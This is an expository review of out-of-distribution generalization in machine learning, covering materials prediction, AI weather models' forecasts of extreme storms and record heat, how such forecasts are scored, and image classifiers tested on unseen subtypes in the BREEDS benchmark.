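Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, used this definition to examine over 700 tests of supposedly unfamiliar materials. In each test, they removed one group from the training data, such as all compounds containing a certain element or all crystals with a certain symmetry. They then predicted the missing group's formation energy, which is the change in energy when a compound forms from its elements. The models ranged from random forests to neural networks and a language model given text descriptions of crystals.

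Most of the tests were easy for the models. When the researchers left out one element at a time from a database of 146,000 materials, a neural network had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, and boosted trees did for 68%. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. The models did badly mainly on compounds of a few nonmetals, such as hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

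To find out why, Li and colleagues drew each model's representation of the materials as a two-dimensional map and measured how densely training examples surrounded each test material. Some tests had far more of their materials in well-covered regions than others.

| Left out of training | Share of test materials in covered regions |
|---|---|
| All elements in the fifth period | 93% |
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% |
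| Magnesium | 76% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |
| Oxygen | 13% |

The few oxygen compounds in regions covered by the training data had an R² above 0.9, while those outside had an R² close to 0. Prediction accuracy therefore varied with coverage, even though every compound in the test contained an element missing from training.

More training data helped only in regions the data already covered. For materials with five or more elements, errors fell steadily as the training set grew. For fluorine, predictions were already poor and got worse when the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 examples. In another database, the error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold when the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials. With the smaller set, the model's errors were centred near zero, but with the larger one it systematically predicted energies that were too high. Li and colleagues describe this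 as overfitting to the training materials and leave its cause open.

A good representation could matter more than a large dataset. With only about 1,200 materials made from six neighbouring metals, boosted trees predicted compounds of a left-out metal with an R² between 0.87 and 0.93. The language model did well on ordinary held-out data but did worst in most tests with a missing element. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because it receives each element's symbol as a separate word, with no information about which elements are similar.

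This definition predicts failure better than the hull does, but it also has weaknesses. The same material can count as inside the training data for one model and outside it for another. The two-dimensional map discards information, and the analyst has to choose the density below which a region counts as uncovered. Predictions for some materials in dense regions still had large errors. A network can also place an unfamiliar input, such as a kind of animal absent from its training data, among familiar ones because it doesn't use the features that distinguish them.

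### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues controlled what their model was trained on, which researchers in most studies of unfamiliar inputs have to work out afterwards. They retrained FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this step to make longer forecasts. The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model.

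Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. For one version of the training data, the researchers deleted every global snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest categories. For a control version, they deleted the same number of snapshots at random but kept all the strong cyclones. They removed strong cyclones only in the western Pacific from a third version and only in the North Atlantic from a fourth. The fifth version kept everything. The researchers trained five networks on each version, with different random starting weights, which gave 25 models.

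The researchers tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, which roughly corresponds to Category 5. They started each forecast from 51 slightly different initial states.

The models trained on all the data forecast these storms fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. The control models did about equally well, so losing a quarter of the data did little harm in itself. The models trained without any strong tropical cyclones failed. Their storms strengthened for about a day, then almost stopped strengthening as the real pressure approached 988 hPa, and the forecast pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast started with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken.

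The models failed only in forecasting the strength of the storms. They forecast the storms' tracks, the weather in general and weaker cyclones about as well as the other models did.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler precedent. In 2019, Scher and Messori trained a network on the Lorenz equations, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. When trained on the full range of solutions, the network reproduced them almost perfectly. When the researchers removed a region from the training data, it did very poorly in that region.

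Models trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean did much better in that ocean than models trained without any strong cyclones. They predicted that every storm there would intensify, and for many storms the forecast pressure fell well below 970 hPa. The model trained without strong western Pacific cyclones matched the model trained on all the data for 3 of the 13 storms in that ocean. It did worse on the rest, possibly because removing those cyclones left only about half as many strong cyclones to learn from.

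### Why strong mid-latitude storms did not help

Every model's training data included pressures below 988 hPa, because the researchers left in storms outside the tropics, where such pressures are common. If "outside the training data" meant outside its range of pressures, the Category 5 storms would not qualify.

Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in how the two kinds of storm work. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, and their winds are strongest near the centre. Mid-latitude storms get theirs from temperature contrasts between air masses. As a result, wind speed rises sharply as pressure falls in the tropics, but much less regularly further north, where very low pressure often occurs with light winds. The network takes in wind, pressure, temperature and humidity together, and the combination found in a strong tropical cyclone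 was missing from its data. This explanation fits the network's success across oceans, since Atlantic and Pacific cyclones work the same way.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme event. Each network took about a week to train on four graphics processors, which was too much computing to repeat with newer systems. Sun and colleagues expect other weather models to have the same limitation because those models learn in a similar way, but have not tested this. They also leave open whether models could learn some other extremes, such as certain heatwaves, from weaker examples.

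### The Dubai rainfall of 2024

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that the airport recorded 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, which averages over larger areas, rainfall in a 100 by 100 kilometre square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that square in the training data of current AI weather models was 33 mm.

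Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that two weather models could forecast amounts above the local record of 33 mm. Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead, but 44 mm one day ahead.

A model could have succeeded here by extrapolating from weaker storms around Dubai, or by applying what it had learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which Sun and colleagues call "translocation". The training data contained such storms. The Dubai storm was an extratropical cyclone, the type common in the mid-latitudes, and others elsewhere in the northern hemisphere had brought up to 126 mm of rain in 12 hours.

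To test the second explanation, the researchers continued training GraphCast on data in which they had capped the rainfall of all similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm and left Dubai's records unchanged. This should have made little difference if the model had been extrapolating from local storms, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm. Its forecast of the winds and pressure pattern remained accurate.

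The result shows that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depends on rainfall elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate. The altered data still contain very powerful storms, now paired with only 30 mm of rain, so even a model capable of extrapolating would falsely learn that rainfall levels off. The cyclone experiment avoids this problem because it removed whole snapshots and left the rest unchanged.

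Translocation may be possible partly because GraphCast uses the same weights everywhere on the globe, so what it learns about moisture and rain over Florida can also affect its forecast for Dubai. Sun and colleagues also found that inputs from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and eastern Pacific influenced its rainfall forecast for Dubai just six hours ahead. They caution that this distant influence does not by itself prove translocation.

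### Unprecedented in one place or in all the data

Meteorologists call rainfall unprecedented after comparing it with the history of the same place, but a global model's training data may include similar rainfall elsewhere. The Dubai storm was unprecedented in Dubai but not in the training data. The same is true of a Category 5 storm in the western Pacific if the model was trained on such storms in the Atlantic. If the training data include no strong tropical cyclones from any region, the storm is unprecedented in the data too, and FourCastNet failed in this case.

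A correct forecast of a local record does not show that a model can extrapolate, because the training data may include similar events from other places. Learning from those events is still useful for places with short weather records, such as much of Africa. Messori and colleagues make the same distinction, and report that AI models generally do worse than physical ones on record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

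To tell the two cases apart, the analyst has to know which combinations of inputs produce the outcome, and then decide whether the data contain a similar case. Checking the most extreme value of each input is not enough, as the mid-latitude storms showed. In Dubai, too, the wind and the humidity were each within the local range, but their combination, which carried an exceptional amount of moisture north, was new to the area.

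The grid operator could also try translocation by adding records from a city where temperatures regularly reach 45 degrees. Days that hot would then be inside the training data. But if most homes in the hotter city have air conditioning and few in the operator's city do, the added records reflect a different relationship between temperature and demand. The model would need air conditioning as an input to use them correctly.

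## Predicting the average versus failing to extrapolate

Sun and colleagues trained models without strong tropical cyclones, and these models underestimated the strength of such storms because their data contained nothing similar. A forecast can also be too mild when the data cover the event well. A model trained with squared error predicts the conditional mean, which is less extreme than the most extreme possible outcomes. More data on extremes would help in the cyclone case, but a model that predicts the mean would still give mild forecasts.

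In 2026, researchers disagreed about which explanation applies to AI weather models, after a study found that they underestimate record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

### Why a perfect forecast of the average looks too mild

Suppose that tomorrow's temperature, measured as a departure from normal, is the sum of two independent parts, S and N. A forecaster can work out S from today's weather, but N is unpredictable. Both are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is S, because N averages zero whatever S is.

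On days that turn out 4 degrees above normal, the forecast averages 2 degrees, because S and N have the same distribution and so each contributes half of the total on average. On days that turn out 6 degrees above normal, the forecast averages 3, so the shortfall grows as the event becomes more extreme. The forecast also exceeds 4 degrees on only 0.4% of days, while the temperature does on 3%.

When this forecast predicts 2 degrees above normal, the temperature averages 2 degrees above normal, so the forecast is unbiased. The shortfall appears only when someone selects days by their actual temperature, because N was positive on most very hot days. The example has no training range, so a failure to extrapolate cannot be the cause.

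The size of the effect depends on how much of the weather is unpredictable. If N accounts for a share v of the variance, the average shortfall is v times the departure from normal. For a 4-degree departure, the shortfall is 2 degrees when v is 0.5 and 0.4 degrees when v is 0.1. Forecasters can predict tomorrow's weather much better than the weather in ten days, so the effect should be small in short-range forecasts.

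### The study of record-breaking weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs HRES, a model that computes future weather from physical equations. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES with three AI models: GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather. All four models give a single value for each place and time.

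The researchers found the most extreme temperatures and wind speeds in ERA5 for each land grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They counted any value in the test year beyond these limits as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is one grid cell at one moment, so a single heatwave can produce many of them.

Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models forecast wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The results for 2018 were similar. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record. HRES underestimated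 heat and wind records only slightly.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models have a systematic problem extrapolating. The forecasts behave as if they had a soft upper limit near the old record, whereas physical equations have no such limit. The researchers acknowledge that training on squared error smooths out peaks, and that newer models, which forecast a range of outcomes, avoid this. But they expect the newer models to have similar difficulty forecasting new records, because those models learn from the same data.

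### Selecting cases by outcome

The perfect forecast in the example also predicts too few extremes and falls further short the larger they are. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves this more generally. An ideal forecast of the mean averages over high and low outcomes. Keeping only the outcomes above some threshold removes the low ones, so the remaining outcomes are higher than the forecast on average. Raising the threshold can increase the shortfall but never reduce it. The proof applies to one forecasting situation at a time, so a curve that pools many places and dates may not follow it exactly.

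Statisticians knew of this problem before AI weather models existed. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday. If the staff check the demand forecast only on such days, it will seem too low even when it is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

Judging forecasts only on disasters also rewards exaggeration, a problem that *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) named. In the temperature example, the days that are more than 4 degrees above normal are 4.8 degrees above it on average. Someone who predicted 4.8 degrees above normal every day of the year would have a typical error of 0.7 degrees on those days, compared with 2.7 for the perfect forecast. Over all days, that person's typical error would be 5.3 degrees, compared with 1.5 for the perfect forecast.

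*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that HRES benefits from this kind of selection because it is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, not an average. That cannot be the whole explanation. In the example, a single simulation would predict S plus a new random number N′, unrelated to the N that occurs. It would predict temperatures more than 4 degrees above normal as often as they occur. But on days that turned out 4 degrees above normal, N′ would still average zero, so the simulation would average 2 degrees, the same as the perfect forecast.

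A smaller shortfall on observed records must therefore have another cause. HRES forecasts may contain more information about the coming event, HRES may predict extremes too often in general, or the data used as the truth may favor HRES.

### Counting false alarms

To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, a score must include the days without a record. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. As with any squared error, the best forecast is the conditional mean, which here is the true probability. If the score covers only days with a record, the penalty is always (1 − p)², and the best strategy is to forecast a record with probability 1 every day.

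Zhang took part in a later study of how much the verdict depends on the score. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a third AI model, Aurora, on forecasts for 2022. HRES generally came first on observed records alone. On a form of squared error that also counts false alarms, all three AI models beat it at longer lead times. For heat records, the models made very different kinds of mistake:

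| Model | Share of records missed | Share of predicted records that did not occur | Records predicted for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest heat records partly because it predicted about 50% more than occurred. For cold and wind, it predicted about the right number of records and still missed fewer than the AI models, so overprediction does not explain those results.

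The score that includes false alarms is also biased, because it penalizes a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. If a forecast is 1 degree below the old record and the outcome is 1 degree above it, the penalty is 1. If the forecast is 1 degree above the record and the outcome is 1 degree below it, the penalty is 3. A health service that fears a missed heatwave more than a needless warning would weigh these errors differently.

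Another approach is to correct each model's overly mild forecasts before scoring them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converts each single forecast into a set of probabilities, based on the outcomes that followed similar forecasts from the same model. A model that is always too mild is not penalized for it, as long as its higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. After the correction, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds.

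This is evidence against a hard upper limit on the forecasts. If a model gave the same forecast for every event beyond the old record, no such correction could distinguish events that broke the record narrowly from those that broke it by a wide margin. However, the researchers fitted the correction to the same outcomes they used for scoring, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contain, not how well a forecaster could have used it at the time.

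### Ensemble forecasts of records

An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts for the same moment whose spread indicates uncertainty. If 10 of its 50 members exceed the old record, the forecast probability of a new record is 20%. The members' average may be well below the record without making the forecast wrong. Ensembles therefore provide a fairer test of Zhang and colleagues' expectation that models of this kind would also struggle with records.

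In October 2026, Van Velthoven and colleagues and Wessel and colleagues each published such a test. They compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS, over land in 2022. Both groups used the Brier score and a second score that also measures how extreme the predicted values are. The second score starts from the continuous ranked probability score,

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz,

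where F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold z. To concentrate on records, the researchers added up only the thresholds beyond a chosen limit, such as the old record.

Suppose the old record is 40 degrees and the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 41 and a standard deviation of 1. If the temperature reaches 43, the penalty is about 1.4, because the forecast gave too little probability to such high values. If it reaches only 38, the penalty is still about 0.6, because the forecast gave a high probability to a new record and none occurred.

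Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, defining records by ERA5 data from 1979 to 2021. For heat, all four scored better than IFS at every lead time from two to ten days. At two days, with the threshold set at the old record, their penalties were 18% to 34% lower than those of IFS. When the researchers raised the threshold by twice the normal year-to-year variation in the month's highest temperature, the advantage grew to between 55% and 62%. If the models had been unable to predict beyond old records, one would expect the advantage to shrink.

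Much of that growing advantage came from fewer false alarms. At the higher threshold, which only 28 cases reached in the year, IFS predicted heat records about eight times as often as they occurred. Even at the old record, about 99% of the gain for Google's WeatherNext 2, one of the AI ensembles, came from cases with no record. When heat records did occur, its overall forecast distribution was slightly worse than that of IFS. In two-day forecasts of the most extreme cold events that occurred, however, all four AI ensembles did better than IFS.

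The results for wind were weaker. Three of the AI ensembles had penalties 16% to 19% lower than those of IFS at two days, but the fourth, a small version of the GenCast model, did 29% worse. At ten days and the higher threshold, only one AI ensemble still outperformed IFS.

Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, using WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast. For forecasts three days ahead, the two models' Brier scores for records were 24% and 21% better, respectively, than those of IFS. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast.

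The heatwave of July 2022 illustrates the difference. In London, the actual temperature was higher than every IFS member predicted 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles, especially GenCast, still gave substantial probability to values near it. In Brussels, the AI ensembles at first predicted temperatures that were too high.

Part of the weakness of IFS is easy to correct. Its members are too similar to one another, and weather services routinely adjust for this using past forecasts. When Wessel and colleagues made this kind of adjustment, IFS missed about as few records as the AI ensembles, although its Brier score was still worse.

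Some of the records in this test may also have been less new to the AI models than they appear. Wessel and colleagues measured records against the years up to 2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021. Its training data may therefore have included values hotter than the records set by 2017. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this problem by using a later baseline.

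### Rankings that depend on the reference data

No dataset records the exact temperature everywhere, so researchers have to treat an estimate as the truth. They can use ERA5 or HRES-fc0, the starting state of each HRES forecast, which comes from a newer ECMWF model at a finer resolution. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

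In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues judged the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0, which is common practice. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid and measured every model against both. The table gives typical errors two days ahead on the records of 2020 that appear in ERA5:

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against HRES-fc0 (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES-fc0 (m/s) |
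|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES is the worst model when scored against ERA5 but the best when scored against HRES-fc0 on the same events. For wind, it is the best against both.

Ensemble rankings also depend on the dataset used for testing. Against HRES-fc0, the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 were generally worse than IFS at the old heat record, though mostly better further beyond it. By contrast, Wessel and colleagues found that models with extra training on HRES-fc0 clearly beat IFS on that dataset but not consistently on ERA5. AI models learn the peculiarities of the dataset they train on, so testing them on the same dataset overstates their skill.

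As a more independent check, Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles again predicted records better than IFS, and WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. The check is not fully independent, because ERA5 and HRES-fc0 both incorporate station measurements.

### Tropical cyclones

The wind results raise the question of how AI ensembles handle the strongest storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares IFS with GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2) on 178 tropical cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and from 2025.

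The AI models were better at predicting where a storm would go. In 2025, FGN gave more probability than IFS to the storm's actual position for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data to compare. GenCast did so for 78%. FGN was also better at locating the strongest winds within a storm.

Both models underestimated the peak winds, while the average error of IFS stayed below 10%. Averaging across ensemble members is a poor explanation for this, because the researchers took each member's strongest wind before averaging. They selected the storms by outcome, which makes any forecast look weaker, but the same selection applied to IFS.

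The training data may explain why the predicted winds were too weak. ERA5 itself underestimates the winds in cyclones, and FGN and GenCast predicted wind speeds close to those in ERA5, even though both models had received further training on HRES-fc0. A model trained on winds that are too weak would predict weak winds even if it didn't average over possible outcomes and the storms resembled those in its training data. Chalumeau and colleagues also found that the models captured the link between strong wind and low pressure almost as well as HRES-fc0 does, so the forecasts had a realistic structure despite their weak winds.

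### How much is left for extrapolation to explain

Zhang and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They repeated the comparison on cases where both HRES and GraphCast had predicted a record, which avoids selecting by outcome. They also evaluated HRES and operational versions of the AI models against the same dataset. Finally, they raised and lowered all the forecasts by varying amounts and counted hits and false alarms at each step, so that a model could match HRES if its only fault was making forecasts that were too mild. HRES performed better in all three tests. The main comparison also put HRES at a disadvantage, because the AI models started from ERA5, which uses observations from up to nine hours after the forecast's starting time, while HRES used observations from only up to three hours after.

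These checks handle selection and mildness well, but the choice of reference less well. The common dataset, HRES-fc0, comes from the same system as HRES. When Van Velthoven and colleagues looked at heat records that both HRES and an AI model had predicted, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5, while HRES had smaller errors against HRES-fc0. For wind, the AI models did better against ERA5 and had mixed results against HRES-fc0.

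Zhang and colleagues' strongest evidence is that the AI models fell furthest behind at short lead times, and the gap narrowed beyond five days. If averaging were the main cause, the gap should be widest at long lead times, where more of the weather is unpredictable. But the choice of reference also matters most in short-range forecasts. Over all land in 2020, HRES's typical temperature error at two days was 1.60 degrees against ERA5 and 0.96 against HRES-fc0. A difference this large can decide a short-range comparison, but it matters less at ten days, when forecast errors are much larger. None of these studies separates this effect from a failure to extrapolate.

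The evidence that AI models are generally unable to predict record heat is therefore weak. For most choices of reference, AI ensembles trained on much the same history predict such records at least as well as the physics-based ensemble. The evidence is stronger that HRES makes smaller errors than the AI models on observed wind records, though smoothing and weak winds in the training data could contribute to the AI models' errors.

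Neither group of critics claims that AI models can extrapolate without limit. Wessel and colleagues write that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, but that such limits do not currently make AI ensembles worse than IFS at forecasting record heat. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that local records like those in this dispute may resemble weather from other regions in a global model's training data, as with the Dubai rainfall.

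Wessel and colleagues recommend experiments that remove extreme events from the training data. The cyclone experiment shows why these are more decisive. All its models minimised the same loss and were tested on the same storms, so averaging and selection affected every version and cannot explain why only the models trained without any strong tropical cyclones failed.

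## Image classifiers that have seen only some members of a category

FourCastNet failed on strong tropical cyclones when researchers removed all such storms from its training data. Image classifiers face a similar problem when their training photographs show only some of what a label covers. A classifier may learn the category "dog" from a few breeds and then be tested on others. "Dog" is still one of its labels, but none of its training photographs showed those breeds.

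### What the classifier has fitted

Suppose an image classifier learns to tell dogs from cats, but the only dogs in its training photographs are bloodhounds and Pekingese. Both breeds have hanging ears and nearly all cats have upright ones, so a rule based on ears gets almost every training photograph right. A rule based on pupils, which stay round in dogs but narrow to slits in cats in bright light, could do equally well. But the ear rule would classify a papillon, a small dog with large upright ears, as a cat, while the pupil rule would classify it as a dog.

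Each rule sets a boundary between dogs and cats in the space of possible images. Training compares boundaries by their average loss on the training photographs, none of which shows a papillon. Moving the boundary so that papillons fall on the cat side does not increase this loss, as long as the bloodhounds, Pekingese and cats stay where they are. Testing on held-out photographs of the same two breeds would not distinguish the rules either. The ear rule may even perform better, because ears are easier to see in a photograph than pupils.

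Training can also discard information needed for a better boundary. Bukchin, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-grained Angular Contrastive Learning with Coarse Labels*, point out that the usual losses ignore how examples are arranged inside a category, as long as the categories are easy to separate. Networks trained this way tend to suppress features that do not help with the broad labels. If ears already separate the dogs from the cats, a network may keep little information about pupils.

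### A commoner breed, a new breed and a rabbit

Subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of kinds within a category. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write the training distribution as a weighted sum over groups of examples, Σ α_g P_g, and the new distribution as Σ β_g P_g. P_g is the distribution of examples in group g, and α_g and β_g are that group's shares of the training data and the new data. In the dog example, each breed is a group.

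Suppose bloodhounds make up 95% of the dog photographs in training and Pekingese 5%, and the classifier gets 98% of bloodhounds and 80% of Pekingese right. Its accuracy on dogs is 97%. If Pekingese later make up half of the dogs, accuracy falls to 89%. As with the grid operator's hot days, the model is no worse on either kind, and giving the rare kind more weight in training can help. An analyst can also minimise the loss of the group that does worst:

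min over f of max over g of E_{P_g}[loss].

The training data contains no papillons. If bloodhounds, Pekingese and papillons each make up a third of the new dog photographs, accuracy could be anywhere from 59%, if the classifier gets every papillon wrong, to 93%, if it gets every one right. The training data cannot narrow this range. Minimising the worst group's loss does not directly help, because it considers only groups with training examples. Yang and colleagues call this problem "attribute generalization" and treat it separately from a change in proportions. They trained over 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets, and found that the methods helped with some types of shift but not with others.

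A rabbit has no correct label at all. Most classifiers compute a score z for each label and convert the scores into probabilities, so that with two labels

P(dog) = e^(z_dog) / (e^(z_dog) + e^(z_cat)).

The probabilities the classifier gives to "dog" and "cat" always add up to 1. That was correct in training, where every photograph showed a dog or a cat. For a rabbit, both probabilities should be zero, but because they must add up to 1, one of the labels gets at least 50%. More training on dogs and cats would not change this. Adding an "other" label requires examples of everything else, and any collection of those would again contain only some members of the category.

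Open-set recognition makes "none of these" a valid answer. *From Open-Vocabulary to Vocabulary-Free Semantic Segmentation* (2025) credits the idea to Scheirer and colleagues. The test set includes categories absent from training, and the model has to reject them while still labelling the known ones correctly. A simple method is to accept the top label only if its probability exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more rabbits but also more dogs, and the method fails on any rabbit the classifier labels with high confidence.

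Papillons make the threshold harder to set. A papillon and a rabbit both differ from everything in the training data, but the classifier should accept the papillon as a dog and reject the rabbit. A method that rejected everything unfamiliar would wrongly reject the papillon, so the decision still depends on whether the classifier has learned what dogs have in common.

### How BREEDS separates old kinds from new ones

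*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2021; first released in 2020) tests whether image classifiers can recognize members of a category that were missing from their training data. It groups ImageNet's detailed labels, such as individual dog breeds, into broader categories. Classifiers learn to predict the broader category from photographs of some kinds within it, and are then tested on photographs of the other kinds. This requires no new photographs or artificial changes to the images.

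ImageNet's labels come from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, but its groups are often unsuitable for recognising objects. For example, umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings", although they look different. The branch for dogs is 25 times larger than the one for cats, so groups at the same level can differ greatly in how specific they are. Some entries belong to more than one group, which would give a photograph two correct answers. The researchers therefore rearranged the hierarchy by hand, grouping objects by appearance and placing equally specific groups at the same level.

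The researchers then split the kinds in each category at random. In the task called Living-17, the training dogs are bloodhounds and Pekingese, while the test dogs are Great Pyrenees and papillons. The classifier learns only the label "dog", so it does not have to name any breed. Bukchin and colleagues, who reused the four tasks, list their sizes:

| Task | Broad categories | Original ImageNet classes | Classes per category |
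|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 260 | 20 |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 240 | 8 |
| Living-17 | 17 | 68 | 4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 26 | 104 | 4 |

Because the old and new kinds come from the same collection, differences in cameras or in how people gathered the photographs should matter little. The random split also makes the new kinds about as difficult as the old ones on average. A large fall in accuracy therefore probably comes from the change of kinds.

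Some studies use the same hierarchy for an easier test. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) varies the proportions of ImageNet classes, using models already trained on ImageNet. This resembles giving a model more pictures of Pekingese, a breed it trained on, rather than its first picture of a papillon.

### How far accuracy falls

Santurkar and colleagues found that standard classifiers lost much of their accuracy on the new kinds. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) repeated the test on two of the BREEDS tasks with five networks trained from scratch. Accuracy fell by 29 to 37 percentage points on Living-17 and by 33 to 39 points on Nonliving-26, depending on the network. The paper also used two larger datasets: 25 broad ImageNet categories, and 25 orders of living things from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife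 photographs. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

| Dataset | Average kinds per category in training | Accuracy on familiar kinds | Accuracy on new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 2 | 89% | 57% |
| Nonliving-26 | 2 | 84% | 45% |
| ImageNet-25 | 15 | 91% | 61% |
| iNaturalist | 137 | 76% | 64% |

Much of what the network learned about bloodhounds and Pekingese also applies to other dogs, because it classifies 57% of examples of new kinds correctly, while guessing at random among 17 categories would be right 6% of the time. But it gets about four in ten of these examples wrong, compared with one in ten examples of familiar kinds.

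Newer network designs did not remove the drop. AlexNet, from 2012, lost 33 points on Living-17, and ConvNeXt, from 2022, lost 32. Held-out accuracy still predicted which networks would do better, since the five networks ranked in the same order on new kinds as on familiar ones in both BREEDS tasks. Santurkar and colleagues had reported the same tendency. In the curve example, by contrast, the ranking inside the data did not indicate which learner would be right at x = 15. A papillon shares many features with the training dogs, so a network that recognises those features better can do better on both familiar and new kinds.

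Seeing more kinds probably helps, although the table alone cannot prove it. The drop on iNaturalist was only 13 points, but that may be because some held-out species look almost the same as relatives in the training data. In a more controlled test, Su and colleagues kept the number of training images per category fixed and raised the number of kinds from one to four. The difference in calibration error between familiar and new kinds fell from 31 to 23 points. Calibration error measures how well the network's confidence matches its accuracy, not accuracy itself, but the result suggests that a few photographs each of four breeds are more useful than many photographs of one.

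### People, robust training and a new last layer

Santurkar and colleagues also tested people, and changing the kinds hardly affected them. This shows that the categories make visual sense and that the new examples are not unusually hard to recognise. It is weaker evidence about how people and networks compare as learners, because an adult has seen many kinds of dog before taking the test and the network has seen only two.

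The researchers then tried training methods meant to make classifiers less sensitive to altered images, such as adding noise or small deliberate distortions during training. Many of these methods slightly improved accuracy on the new kinds but sometimes reduced accuracy on the familiar ones. The gains were much smaller than those such methods achieve on corrupted images, which is unsurprising. A noisy photograph of a bloodhound still shows a bloodhound, so learning to ignore the noise teaches a classifier little about papillons.

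Another experiment tested whether the failure lies in the boundary or in the features. The earlier layers of a network convert an image into features, and the last layer uses them to draw the boundary between categories. The researchers kept the earlier layers and retrained only the last one on labelled photographs of the new kinds. This restored only part of the lost accuracy, so some of the information needed to separate the new dogs from everything else was missing from the features or present in a form that a single layer could not use. The benefits of robust training often grew after the last layer was retrained, which suggests that robust training had improved the features more than accuracy with the original boundary showed.

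Retraining the last layer is useful when someone can collect labelled photographs of the new breeds, but those breeds are then part of the training data.

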